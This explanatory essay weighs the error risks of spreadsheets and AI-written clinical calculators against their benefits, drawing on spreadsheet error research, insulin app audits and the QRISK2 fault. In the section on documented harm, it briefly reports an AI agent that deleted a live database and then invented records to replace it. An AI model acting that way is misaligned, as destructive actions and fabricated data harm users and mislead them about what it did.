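People remember the errors they caught and cannot count the ones they missed. Panko argues that catching a few errors therefore makes builders more confident, because it feels like proof that they are good at it. He borrows the idea from a simulator study of ship's officers. Skilled officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill each time they steered clear.

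The rise in confidence during the warning experiment fits this explanation, and Panko presents it as support, but it is not strong evidence because he did not record how many errors each student caught while working. People might also feel more confident simply because they have finished and have a tidy set of figures in front of them.

A builder who doesn't test a spreadsheet finishes sooner and avoids a tedious job, while any penalty is uncertain and usually comes much later. Panko compares this to speeding, which gets drivers home earlier on nearly every trip. In an unpublished study he mentions, developers often said they couldn't see how their spreadsheet could contain an error when they had spent "so much time" testing it. When asked whether that meant 20% to 40% of their working time, which is closer to what software companies spend, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

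In the dissertation *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors* (2005), Takaki watched some builders think aloud and saw the same lack of testing. Takaki suggests that overconfident people stop looking for errors too soon. But among builders who were equally confident about their spreadsheets, those who believed strongly in their own ability made fewer errors than those who were less sure of it, so some confidence is evidently justified.

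### When experts judge their own accuracy well

Research on experts suggests that experience teaches people how often they are wrong only in some occupations, so experienced doctors may not judge this better than students do. Panko cites a comparison between expert bridge players and blackjack dealers. The bridge players judged their chances accurately, but the dealers, who had seen a huge number of hands, did no better than people with no special knowledge of blackjack. Bridge players find out how every hand ended and analyse it afterwards, while dealers go straight on to the next hand. James Shanteau, who reviewed studies of many kinds of expert in 1992, concluded that experts are well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback about their errors.

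Most spreadsheet builders are in the dealers' position. They may use a spreadsheet for years without anyone checking it and telling them what was wrong. Whether clinicians find out about a mistake in a calculator depends on the mistake. Someone may well notice if it gives ten times the right dose, but a calculator that gives 10% too much of a fairly safe medicine could run for years without anyone connecting it to a patient's headache. No known study has measured how much feedback clinicians get on the tools they build, so this is an inference from what experts in other fields need.

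Feedback doesn't always work either. Sieck and Arkes, psychologists at Ohio State University, asked people to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that got 77% of the jurors right, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident. Telling them the right answers or giving them ordinary feedback on their calibration didn't reduce their overconfidence. Only an enhanced version of the calibration feedback did, and it also made them use the equation more. Panko's single line of bold type was a very light treatment by comparison, and he recommended a study in which people would build several spreadsheets and get detailed feedback on each.

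### Checking someone else's spreadsheet

Researchers usually measure how well checking works by planting errors in a spreadsheet and asking people who did not build it to find them. The share they find is the detection rate. Panko reports an average rate of 60% across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

Dennis Galletta and colleagues published one of the earliest experiments on finding spreadsheet errors in 1993. Their 30 certified accountants and 30 MBA students found 56% of the errors on average. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students working alone each inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and found 63%. The experimenter took care to stop them from hurrying. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and financial regulation, adds that this spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas and took roughly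 45 minutes to inspect. The students missed more than a third of the errors despite working carefully on a small spreadsheet, and they were also overconfident about their checking.

It is less clear whether experience helps. In Galletta's experiment, the accountants found slightly more errors than the MBA students. But people with more spreadsheet experience found no more errors than people with less and only worked faster, as Panko (2007) notes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*. Bishop and McDaid (2008) got a different result in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*. They gave a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%, and the professionals were quicker.

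Bishop and McDaid suggest that Galletta's team may have missed the benefit of experience because it relied on participants' own descriptions of their expertise. That is plausible, though 13 volunteers is a small sample. Even if professionals find more errors, they still left more than a quarter uncorrected.

The professionals also did worse than the students on an error that would be worrying in a dose calculator. A formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, but instructions on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice, and those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first visit. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine the number in it. Another formula referred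 to the wrong cell on a different worksheet. Again 38% corrected it, but a further 46% noticed something was wrong and corrected it wrongly.

### Which errors people miss

People checking spreadsheets find 60% of errors on average, but the rate varies widely from one error to another. In 2004 Warren Anderson asked 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average, to find 15 planted errors, and Aurigemma and Panko reprint the results for each error. Participants found 37% overall, and nobody found all 15. Between 55% and 58% spotted errors such as a sum that included extra cells or a typed "25" where the formula should have referred to cell C25. Only 15% noticed a number stored as text, 6% found a mistake in a lookup formula, and 2% found a date problem related to the year 2000.

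A clinician would need a lookup formula for a dose that depends on a patient's age band, and a spreadsheet can leave a number stored as text out of a total without warning. People who know medicine well might have no reason to know either of these things.

Panko has proposed detection rates for different kinds of error: 85% to 99% for slips in typing and pointing, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, including omissions. He says these numbers are rough, and Anderson's results don't fit them neatly. Anderson's participants found only 32% of typing errors in the data. The error they found most often, at 58%, was a formula that left out a variable.

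The word "omission" may cover two different situations, which would explain why that last result seems to contradict the idea that omissions are nearly invisible. If the ward doctor's spreadsheet has a cell for the drug's maximum dose that no formula uses, an alert colleague can notice the unused cell. If the doctor never entered a maximum dose, the colleague has to know that one exists. Allwood's students made few omissions, but Panko notes that those few tended to escape detection and so made up a disproportionate share of the remaining errors. A detection rate of zero is surely too pessimistic, but the rate for the most dangerous omissions is probably well below 60%.

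Planted errors also tend to be simpler than the mistakes people make by accident, because a researcher has to think of them first. Aurigemma and Panko therefore gave students spreadsheets that still contained the accidental mistakes of the students who built them. The students found about the same share of errors as people do in experiments with planted errors, which suggests that the 60% average isn't just due to planted errors being easy to find. Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial product, Spreadsheet Professional, did far worse than the students and were almost useless on these accidental mistakes, even though the researchers judged both programs generously.

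Detection rates for program code are lower still. Panko estimates that a person inspecting software alone finds 20% to 40% of the errors, although he estimated 40% to 60% in an earlier paper. These ranges differ enough that any single detection rate is best treated as approximate.

### Why three checkers don't find nearly everything

After his 60 students had inspected the spreadsheet alone, Panko put them into 20 groups of three to inspect it again. The groups found 83% of the errors. This improved on the students' individual results, but by less than one would expect from simple arithmetic.

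A checker who finds 63% of errors misses 37%. If three checkers miss errors independently of each other, the chance that all three miss the same one is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. Together they should find:

1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 95%

The same shortfall appears in other studies. Bishop and McDaid calculated what every possible trio of their students would have corrected between them, without putting the students into groups. Panko summarises a similar comparison for software by Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono.

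| Study | One person | Three people, if misses were independent | Three people, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students, spreadsheet | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, software | 23% | 54% | 44% |

Bad teamwork can't be the main reason. The members of Bishop and McDaid's trios never worked together, so nobody could have talked anyone out of a correct finding. In Panko's experiment, only one group left out an error that a member had already found. Differences in skill don't explain it either if checkers are assigned to groups at random, because strong checkers' finds then offset weak checkers' misses on average.

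The remaining explanation is that some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose that four of the eight errors are easy, with 95% of people finding each one, and four are hard, with only 31% finding each one. One person still finds 63% of the errors on average. Three people will almost certainly find all the easy errors, but there is about a one in three chance that they all miss any given hard one, so the group finds 84% on average. These two rates are invented, but they show how a mixture of easy and hard errors could produce almost exactly what Panko measured.

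Panko found that the groups never discovered a new error when they met, and only pooled what their members had already found. He wondered whether the meeting was necessary. The extra people did help, mostly with the difficult errors, which a single checker is likely to miss. How companies organise such inspections and how slowly people have to read for them to work matter more when the task is to keep up with code from an AI.

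Three colleagues in a hospital department who trained in the same specialty and use the same guideline may be even more alike in what they overlook than Panko's students were. Adding a fourth would then find few additional errors, and a pharmacist or someone who knows spreadsheets well might find more. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested mixed groups of that kind.

### Checking your own work

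All the detection rates so far except Allwood's come from people who checked someone else's work. A doctor who builds a calculator alone will usually check it alone, and the evidence on how well people check their own work is scarcer and worse.

In the 1996 Wall experiment, Panko returned the spreadsheets to most of the students and asked them to find and fix any errors. He first gave them 20 minutes of instruction on how to do this, but didn't tell them whether their spreadsheet was wrong. Nineteen of these students had an incorrect spreadsheet. Three of them (16%) corrected it, and twelve changed nothing. The other four made changes but still had the wrong answer, including one who started with two errors and finished with three. No one with a correct spreadsheet introduced an error.

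Three out of 19 is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to about 40%. Even the top of that range is well below the 60% of errors that people find in other people's spreadsheets. Panko gives two possible reasons for the gap. The thinking that led someone into an error may also prevent them from seeing it afterwards. The students' spreadsheets were also often badly laid out, while the researchers' test spreadsheets were easy to read.

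Layout is probably not the main reason, because Aurigemma and Panko's participants did about as well as usual on spreadsheets that other students had built. But the comparison has other problems. Over half of the errors in the Wall experiment were omissions, which are hard for anyone to find. The students had also had a chance to catch mistakes while building, so the 16% measures only how well they found errors they had already overlooked. People correct many of their errors as they work; Allwood and Montgomery's participants caught 45% of theirs. To measure the effect of ownership, researchers would have to give the same spreadsheets to their builders and to strangers, and no known experiment has done so.

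Even with those doubts, the figures give a rough idea of how much each kind of check helps. If a doctor writes a risk score with ten formulas by hand at the laboratory error rate of 3.9%, the chance that it contains at least one error is 33% before any further checking. If the doctor looks it over again and finds 16% of the errors, the chance falls only to about 28%. A colleague who finds 60% would bring it down to about 15%, and three colleagues who find 83% between them, to about 6%.

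These figures assume that each error is as easy to find as the average one in the experiments, and that whoever finds it also fixes it correctly. A missing maximum dose can be harder to find. If neither the ward doctor nor the three colleagues know that the medicine has one, all four can read both formulas in the dose spreadsheet, correctly agree that the arithmetic is right, and still miss the error.

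## The case that AI-written clinical tools carry the same danger

The danger that spreadsheet risk researchers describe comes mostly from how people make and share spreadsheets. Somebody with no software training builds a tool quickly, hardly tests it and passes it to colleagues who can't see how it works. If so, an AI model that writes better formulas than a tired doctor removes only part of the danger. It may also make the rest worse by letting people build many more tools they don't understand.

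Many of these researchers belong to the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG), which published several of Panko's papers in its conference proceedings. Its members were warning about spreadsheets in medicine long before chatbots could write calculators.

### Clinical spreadsheets that anyone could download

When Croll and Butler wrote *Spreadsheets in Clinical Medicine* (2007), they knew of no earlier study of spreadsheet errors in medicine, although their search of PubMed, an index of medical research, returned more than 800 references to spreadsheets. In one article they found, the author listed 20 formulas for readers to type into a spreadsheet that estimates the probability of a disease after a test. The author then told readers that the spreadsheet was ready for use, without suggesting that they check it first.

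Croll and Butler also tested three clinical spreadsheets from the web. One, from a site for nurse anaesthetists, calculated drug doses for children before, during and after surgery. The other two came from Medal, whose calculators were still spreadsheets at the time. One estimated the risk of heart problems in patients having non-cardiac surgery, and the other helped doctors decide whether to assess an elderly patient for hidden depression.

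All three had numbers such as drug doses or risk scores typed directly into their formulas. In the ward doctor's spreadsheet, this would mean a formula that multiplies the weight by 15 rather than by a labelled cell containing 15. The answer is the same until the recommended dose changes. Then somebody has to know that the old dose is in the formula and change it, and Croll and Butler thought there was a very high risk that nobody would.

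The spreadsheets also relied on nested conditions, in which one IF sits inside another. Croll and Butler considered these among the most error-prone formulas and recommended lookup tables instead. But lookup tables may also be risky, since only 6% of the people in Warren Anderson's experiment found a mistake in a lookup formula.

None of the files properly checked what users entered. The two from Medal warned about blank cells but would have accepted text where a number belonged. The anaesthesia spreadsheet would have calculated doses for a six-month-old who weighed 300 pounds and was six feet tall. It also described a few doses in micrograms but gave the results in milligrams, and confusing the two causes a thousandfold error.

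Nothing in the files explained how they worked. The websites gave brief instructions, but a nurse who got the file from a colleague might never see them. That nurse wouldn't hear about a correction either, because the people who made the spreadsheet couldn't know who had copies. A password was supposed to stop users from changing the anaesthesia spreadsheet, but Croll and Butler got round it by pasting the contents into a new sheet.

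Croll and Butler are spreadsheet specialists, and they say they didn't know enough medicine to tell whether any dose was wrong. They documented poor construction, which makes errors more likely and harder to find, but they confirmed no clinical errors. Three files are also far too few to give an error rate.

### A formula for atropine

Croll and Butler print only one formula in full, and it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a dose is wrong. It calculates a child's dose of atropine, one of the drugs the spreadsheet lists for use before an operation.

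The formula multiplies the child's weight in kilograms by 0.02 to get a dose in milligrams. Two nested IF functions then raise any dose below 0.1 mg to 0.1 mg and lower any dose above 0.6 mg to 0.6 mg.

For a 3-kilogram baby, 3 × 0.02 is 0.06 milligrams. This is below the minimum, so the spreadsheet shows 0.10 milligrams. For a 20-kilogram child, 20 × 0.02 is 0.40 milligrams, which is within the limits, so the spreadsheet shows it unchanged.

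Croll and Butler place the formula in cell L7, but row 7 is for atropine injected into a vein and is labelled 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. The 0.02 label is in row 6, for injection into a muscle. Either the spreadsheet used the wrong number or the paper gives the wrong cell.

If the spreadsheet was wrong, it would have given a dose of 0.40 milligrams for injection into the vein of a 20-kilogram child, when the label implies 0.20. If L7 is a misprint for L6, 0.40 milligrams matches the label for muscle injections, and the paper doesn't show which formula row 7 contained. A misprint seems more likely, because Croll and Butler say the 0.02 comes from the label and don't mention a mismatch.

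The table shows what the formula gives with each number, assuming that the minimum and maximum stay the same.

| Weight | Dose using 0.02 mg/kg | Dose using 0.01 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Left blank | 0.10 mg | 0.10 mg |
| 3 kg | 0.10 mg | 0.10 mg |
| 20 kg | 0.40 mg | 0.20 mg |
| 40 kg | 0.60 mg | 0.40 mg |
| 70 kg | 0.60 mg | 0.60 mg |

The two versions agree for anyone who weighs 5 kilograms or less, or 60 kilograms or more. Between 10 and 30 kilograms, one dose is exactly double the other. A doctor who tested the wrong version on a newborn and a large teenager would get the right answer both times and could reasonably conclude that the formula worked. A nurse could catch the error by multiplying 20 by 0.01, but people use the spreadsheet to avoid doing that multiplication.

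The first row of the table shows a flaw that doesn't depend on where the formula belongs. The part of the spreadsheet that Croll and Butler reproduce shows 0.10 milligrams for both kinds of atropine injection and zero for every other drug, presumably because nobody had entered a weight. Excel treats the blank cell as zero, which is below the minimum, so the formula returns a believable dose when no weight has been entered. Croll and Butler don't comment on this mistake, though recognizing it takes no medical knowledge.

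An AI model asked for a dose with a minimum and a maximum could easily write the same formula. It might not add a check for a missing weight unless the doctor thinks to ask for one.

### Insulin apps with correct arithmetic

Better evidence about unsafe doses comes from phone apps that people wrote before AI models could write them. In August 2013, Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues searched the British app stores for English-language apps that calculate a dose of fast-acting insulin (*Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, 2015). They found 46, all for patients, counting nine apps twice because they were available for both iPhone and Android. Two reviewers separately tested each app with ordinary, missing and extreme values.

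In the usual calculation, the app divides the carbohydrate in a meal by the amount that one unit of insulin covers. It then adds a correction, which is the difference between the patient's current and target blood glucose, divided by the amount that one unit lowers glucose. If a patient needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a meal with 60 grams requires 6 units. If the patient's glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, the target is 6 and each unit lowers glucose by 2, the correction adds 2 units, for a total of 8.

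Huckvale and colleagues could identify the formula behind 21 of the 46 apps, and 18 of those 21 calculated it correctly. But 19 of the 21 could still show an incorrect or inappropriate dose when the user had entered everything correctly, as could 31 (67%) of all 46 apps.

Thirteen apps treated a missing glucose reading as zero. In the example above, the correction would change from plus 2 units to minus 3, and the app would recommend 3 units instead of 8. Six apps failed to reduce the dose for a meal when the patient's glucose was below target. Of the 19 apps that made users press a button to calculate, 14 left the old answer on the screen after the user changed the numbers.

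The apps checked input as poorly as the spreadsheets that Croll and Butler tested. Forty-two of the 46 apps failed to check some or all of the numbers that users entered, and 27 would calculate a dose even when a value was missing. Only one app had no problems by the researchers' criteria, and paid apps were no better than free ones.

The developers who replied to the researchers often described their app as a personal project, prompted by a relative's or friend's needs. They are fairly similar to clinicians who build their own tools, except that many seemed not to fully understand the medicine. A diabetes specialist would know that a missing reading isn't zero, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone remember to clear an old answer from the screen. A specialist who never tries leaving the glucose field blank also may not find out how the app handles a missing reading.

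Huckvale and colleagues could not say whether the apps had harmed anyone, although people had downloaded them at least 105,000 times. *Popular Diabetes Apps and the Impact of Diabetes App Use*, a survey of people with diabetes on social media, offers a little evidence from real use. Of 120 people with type 1 diabetes who used an app to calculate insulin doses, 29 said it had given wrong results. Some of the 29 may have been mistaken, and some of the rest may not have noticed errors.

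Mistakes also persisted. By the end of the nine-month review, 41 of the apps were still available. Developers had updated 18 of them but had fixed only one of the problems the researchers knew about.

### A risk score that was wrong for seven years

Amateurs built many of the insulin apps, but a professional company can also turn a sound formula into a faulty tool. QRISK2 estimates a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and doctors use it to help decide whom to offer drugs such as statins. Doctors and academics developed the formula, and the software company TPP built a calculator for it into SystmOne, its record system for GPs in England.

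In 2016 TPP announced that the QRISK2 calculator built into SystmOne had been giving some patients the wrong score. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes for patients' conditions were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it. TPP then made further mistakes when matching QRISK2's codes to the different set in SystmOne. The fault affected between 260,000 and 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, and some of the scores dated back to 2009.

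The formula was sound. NHS England explained in a letter, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, that scores could be wrong when the calculator was filled in automatically from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right score, as did those who used QRISK2 online. Testing the formula with patient details typed in by hand would therefore not have revealed the problem.

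Most of the errors were small, which probably helped them go unnoticed. The main danger was that an error might move a patient across a treatment threshold. The threshold for offering statins was a 10% risk, so a patient whose true risk was 11% might miss out on treatment because the screen showed 9%, which looks just as plausible. TPP expected doctors to need to see only a "handful" of such patients again. The MHRA (2016), which regulates medical devices in Britain, judged the overall risk to patients low.

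GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that pop-up alerts had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool. A warning doesn't necessarily stop people from using a convenient calculator.

A doctor who asks an AI for a calculator that reads patients' records could make the same kind of mistake. The doctor might check the formula against the published version, see that it matches and never discover that the tool fails to recognise one of the codes for diabetes. Ardens, which makes tools for GP record systems, cites the 2016 fault as a reason for caution about building a calculator for QRISK3, the next version of the score.

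An error in a home-made calculator would affect far fewer patients than the QRISK2 error did, but it would be harder to correct. TPP could switch off the QRISK2 calculator everywhere, work out new scores and give each practice a list of patients to review. If the ward doctor's spreadsheet has spread by email to four hospitals, nobody can switch it off or find every child whose dose it calculated.

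### More spreadsheets, and fewer people who understand them

EuSpRIG has collected public reports of spreadsheet disasters for two decades. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, sorted 121 of these cases, from 1995 to 2026, by what went wrong. They got their initial categories from ChatGPT and revised them while going through the cases by hand. Wrong formulas accounted for 35 cases, mistakes in entering data for 19, and mistakes in moving or rearranging data for 17. These ordinary errors make up 71 of the 121 cases and occur throughout the period. In 1995 the investment company Fidelity left out a minus sign and turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because somebody entered the wrong date.

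Several of the 121 cases come from health care. A badly organised workbook led a recruitment office to mark every trainee anaesthetist in Wales as "unappointable", and a mistake in a spreadsheet of ventilation requirements delayed the opening of a children's hospital in Edinburgh. Judging by their titles, however, none of the 121 involves a calculator that gave a dose or risk score for an individual patient.

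The collection can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, traced to a spreadsheet and reported publicly. It leaves out mistakes that people caught in time and probably most of those that did little damage. A wrong dose that made one child drowsy would probably not be included.

A spreadsheet doesn't need to be complicated to cause serious trouble. Thorne and Collins argue that a small spreadsheet used to make an important decision deserves more checking than a large one with little influence. By that standard, the ward doctor's two formulas deserve more checking than most corporate budget spreadsheets.

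Thorne and Collins expect AI to add to these failures, partly because it lets people produce more spreadsheets in less time. Suppose a hospital department builds two ten-formula calculators a year by hand. At Panko's laboratory error rate of 3.9% per formula, about one in three will contain an error, or about two every three years. If AI cuts the error rate to 1% but the department now builds 20 calculators a year, about one in ten will be faulty, or about two every year. The department would produce three times as many faulty calculators, even though each one is much less likely to contain an error. Apart from Panko's rate, these numbers are invented, and whether patients would be worse off depends on what the calculators replace, since doctors also make mistakes when they work out doses by hand.

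People may also find it harder to inspect formulas they didn't write. Thorne and Collins illustrate the value of a builder's knowledge with the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race. Experienced staff knew that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed an informal correction. After they left, nobody made it, and in 2026 the race was about 37 metres too short. When AI writes a spreadsheet, there may never be anyone who has that kind of knowledge.

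Alqheedan and Alzughaibi make a similar argument about code and call the problem "comprehension abdication". Programmers have always relied on software they haven't read, such as operating systems and libraries of ready-made functions, but they could explain the part they wrote themselves. A clinician who vibe codes a calculator without looking at the code can't explain even that part, so they can't predict how the calculator might fail.

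This is a good argument against a web app whose code nobody has read. It is weaker against a small spreadsheet, where the ward doctor can click on both formulas and understand them in a minute. It also depends on people having understood their spreadsheets well when they wrote the formulas themselves, but few of Panko's students could correct their own faulty wall bids.

Thorne and Collins also think AI will change the pattern of errors. It may make fewer typing slips but repeat the same wrong formula wherever people reuse it. Spreadsheet users already copy formulas from cell to cell and file to file, but doctors in different hospitals might now get the same mistake by separately asking the same AI model for the same calculator. If they compared their spreadsheets, the matching answers would reassure them. Thorne and Collins don't discuss this possibility, and there is no evidence yet that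 it has happened. A single good test could expose such an error wherever it appears, but, as the atropine formula shows, someone has to choose a weight at which the error makes a difference.

All of this is a forecast, which Thorne and Collins base partly on tests of AI-written formulas from 2023 to 2025 and partly on a survey by Lee and colleagues that linked confidence in AI to less critical thinking. The test results may not hold for the models that clinicians use now. Thorne and Collins also acknowledge that AI could help, for example by finding and correcting errors in generated formulas.

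### No documented harm so far

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI-written clinical calculator harmed a patient or nearly did. In July 2026, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi reported that no incident in the academic literature had been traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool. They also found none in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device problems. A brief and far from exhaustive search of news reports, PubMed and preprints in December 2026 also found nothing.

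Alqheedan and Alzughaibi think the most plausible explanation is that these tools are so new. They may be right, but the record would look the same if the tools were safe, and it might look the same if they were causing harm, because cases have no obvious way to come to light. The ward doctor's spreadsheet has no manufacturer to report a fault, and a doctor who doesn't think of a spreadsheet as a medical device is unlikely to report it as one. Thousands of practices used a faulty QRISK2 calculator for years, so a wrong formula on a single ward could easily escape notice.

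Vibe coding has caused serious failures outside medicine. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe an AI agent that deleted a live database and then invented records to replace it, and a security failure that exposed the identity documents of more than 70,000 people. These incidents involved lost and exposed data rather than wrong calculations.

The closest medical example is a study of a chatbot's answers. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes errors about medicines made by OpenEvidence, a question-answering platform for clinicians, including a dangerously high dose. A clinician who copied such a dose into a calculator would repeat it for every patient, but the study did not test calculators.

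Clinicians are already building tools that could harm patients if they are wrong. *Rapid Design and Deployment of a Pediatric Antibiotic and Sepsis Calculator* (Webb, 2025) describes one built with language models for seriously ill children. Healthy Debate (2025) reports that clinicians have vibe coded calculators for tapering prednisone, a steroid that patients often have to reduce in stages. If each stage is calculated from the one before, an early mistake will carry through the rest of the schedule.

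Some of the habits that worried Croll and Butler also persist. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes a program for tracking radioactive implants that medical physicists wrote with AI. No outside software engineer reviewed it, and the team wrote no automated tests. The physicist who developed it tested it by hand, and other staff tested it while using it in the clinic. The stakes are lower because the program keeps an inventory and doesn't calculate doses, and the team was unusually open about what it left undone.

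Ong and colleagues encourage clinicians to try vibe coding, but they say that nobody should rely on it alone for a tool whose failure could harm a patient, unless they have the technical knowledge or get help from someone who does. Their warning applies to a dose calculator for a children's ward.

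## The case for letting clinicians build tools with AI

AI-written calculators should be judged against what clinicians would use without them. The ward doctor still has to give the child a dose, and without a spreadsheet will work it out on paper, on a phone or mentally. Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at eye hospitals, make the fullest case for letting clinicians build such tools. They argue from their own experience as early users and did not measure how often the tools are wrong.

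### Needs too small for a software company

Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of software needs in medicine, meaning many small problems that each affect too few people to interest a vendor. A hospital's electronic record system has to serve every department, so it often lacks the one calculation a particular clinic does all day. The clinicians there know what they want, but until recently most could neither write the code nor pay someone else to. In Healthy Debate's *The software we deserve*, a health sciences student and a hospital doctor in Canada put the cost of conventional development at tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and say a vibe-coded prototype can cost less than $30.

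A British survey supports the claim that vendors leave gaps. The MHRA, the medical device regulator, asked about an exemption that lets health institutions make devices for their own patients. In the MHRA's *Health Institution Exemption* (2025), 51% of the 137 respondents said they used the exemption, and software was the most common thing they made. When asked why, 91% said no commercial alternative existed and 64% said the available products didn't suit their needs. The MHRA expects institutions to look for a commercial product first, so respondents had some reason to give those answers.

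Clinicians may also be better than programmers at deciding what a tool should do. Robert Pearl, an American physician, argues that writing code will no longer be the hard part, and that builders will instead need to define a problem, choose the data and decide what action should follow, as doctors do every day. Somebody would have to tell a programmer that a medicine has a maximum dose, but a paediatrician may already know. Professional programmers also get medical details wrong, as TPP did with the codes for QRISK2. But a clinician may not know that Excel treats a blank weight as zero.

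Ong and colleagues compare vibe coding to the arrival of personal computers, when people built spreadsheets for family budgets because they knew their own finances best. The comparison both supports and weakens their case, because Panko's error rates come from people who built their own spreadsheets. But Panko didn't measure the benefits of those spreadsheets. People kept using spreadsheets, presumably because even a flawed one was often more useful than none.

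Some benefits don't depend on using the tool on patients. To build a working prototype, a clinician has to turn a vague idea into exact steps, and colleagues who try it can point out what doesn't fit their work. Ong and colleagues think clinicians can also explain a need to professional developers better with a prototype than with a written request. Nassehi found his history-taking chatbot most useful for online consultations and for patients with psychological or social concerns, but gave it up after a month. A practice that had paid a company to build it would have spent much more to learn the same thing.

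### Compared with calculating by hand

Ong and colleagues say that counting weeks on a calendar is prone to error, especially in a busy clinic, but they give no error rate. A proper comparison needs rates measured in doctors and nurses doing their usual calculations. Panko's base error rate for simple mental work, 1% to 5% per step, is a rough substitute.

Suppose 25 doctors each calculate doses by hand for 500 children, one dose per child. If each dose takes two steps and the doctors get 2% of steps wrong, about 4% of the doses will be wrong, which is 20 per doctor and 500 in total.

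Suppose each doctor has a spreadsheet with two formulas, and 2% of those formulas are wrong. About one spreadsheet in 25 will contain an error. If the error affects every patient, one doctor will give 500 wrong doses and the other 24 will give none.

The expected number of wrong doses is the same either way, but the spreadsheets are far easier to check. A colleague who finds 60% of errors can look over the 25 spreadsheets once and reduce that number from 500 to 200. To do the same for doses worked out by hand, the colleague would have to check all 12,500. This is probably the best argument for the ward doctor's spreadsheet, and it holds even if AI writes formulas no better than doctors do.

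The argument requires somebody to check the spreadsheet. It also leaves out mistyped weights, which a spreadsheet doesn't prevent. A nurse who recalculates each dose independently catches a doctor's slip and would also catch a faulty formula, but the hospital loses that protection if the nurse starts relying on the spreadsheet.

A spreadsheet may also replace something better than mental arithmetic. If the hospital's prescribing system already calculates the dose with a tested formula, the ward doctor's spreadsheet adds risk for little benefit. According to the article in Healthy Debate, open-source medical calculators once raised similar worries, and many are now standard practice. But somebody is more likely to spot a mistake in a calculator with thousands of users and a public formula than in one that a single doctor uses on one ward.

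### An injection calculator and an eyedrop calendar

Ong and colleagues' first example is the calculator that took less than 15 minutes to build. Many patients with eye disease need regular injections into the eye. Doctors set the gap between injections at four to 16 weeks, and lengthen or shorten it by two to four weeks at a time depending on how the eye responds. Clinics run late and patients miss appointments, so the actual gap may differ from the planned one, and the doctor needs to know the actual gap.

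Suppose a patient's last injection was on 3 March and the next visit is on 12 May. The gap is 70 days, or ten weeks. If the eye looks healthy, the doctor might try twelve weeks next. A doctor who thinks only eight weeks have passed might choose ten, and the patient would have injections more often than necessary.

The builder described a page with two date fields, the second set to today's date by default. The page shows the gap in weeks and days. Ong and colleagues estimate that it saves about 30 seconds per patient, though they don't say how they arrived at that figure. At that rate, the time saved over 30 patients would make up for fifteen minutes of building.

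Even simple date arithmetic can go wrong. If the code counts the hours between midnight on two dates and rounds down to whole days, it may lose a day when the clocks go forward. In Britain that happens in late March, so the page would show 3 March to 12 May as nine weeks and six days instead of ten weeks. A test with two June dates would not reveal the fault. There is no sign that the real calculator has this bug, and a one-day error would hardly matter when doctors change the gap by at least two weeks.

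The second example, the Cataract Calendar, is for patients who have had eye surgery. They may need up to three kinds of eyedrops, sometimes on a tapering schedule, and many get confused or forget. Ong and colleagues cite electronic monitoring studies in which patients took only half of their doses on average. The calendar won a 2024 competition at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for ways to help these patients.

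Its builders made the prototype with Lovable. A user enters which eye had surgery, the date and whether the patient has diabetes, and the tool produces a month-by-month schedule of drops that patients can print. The team has collected comments from patients but has not yet tested whether the calendar helps them take their drops. Before a pilot, the team plans to run quality checks and review how the tool handles patient information. The checks will need to cover patients with and without diabetes, because an error that affects only one group won't show up in tests on the other.

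### Three tiers of risk

Ong and colleagues propose three tiers of checks, based on who will use a tool and what for.

| Tier | Tools it covers | Main checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal tools that use no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions | The builder tests the tool and keeps a record of the prompts and logic | Date or interval calculator |
| 2 | Administrative or workflow tools for a team, which may affect care indirectly | A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the builder tells the IT or information governance team | Department scheduling tool |
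| 3 | Tools that patients use, that handle identifiable data or that could directly influence clinical decisions | The institution validates and reviews the tool before use, with help from professional developers, and considers whether it is a medical device | Clinical risk calculator |

Ong and colleagues place the injection calculator in Tier 1, but it doesn't fit their definition. The doctor enters the date of a patient's last injection and uses the answer to help choose the next one. They justify the Tier 1 placement by saying that only the builder uses the calculator and that the arithmetic is simple.

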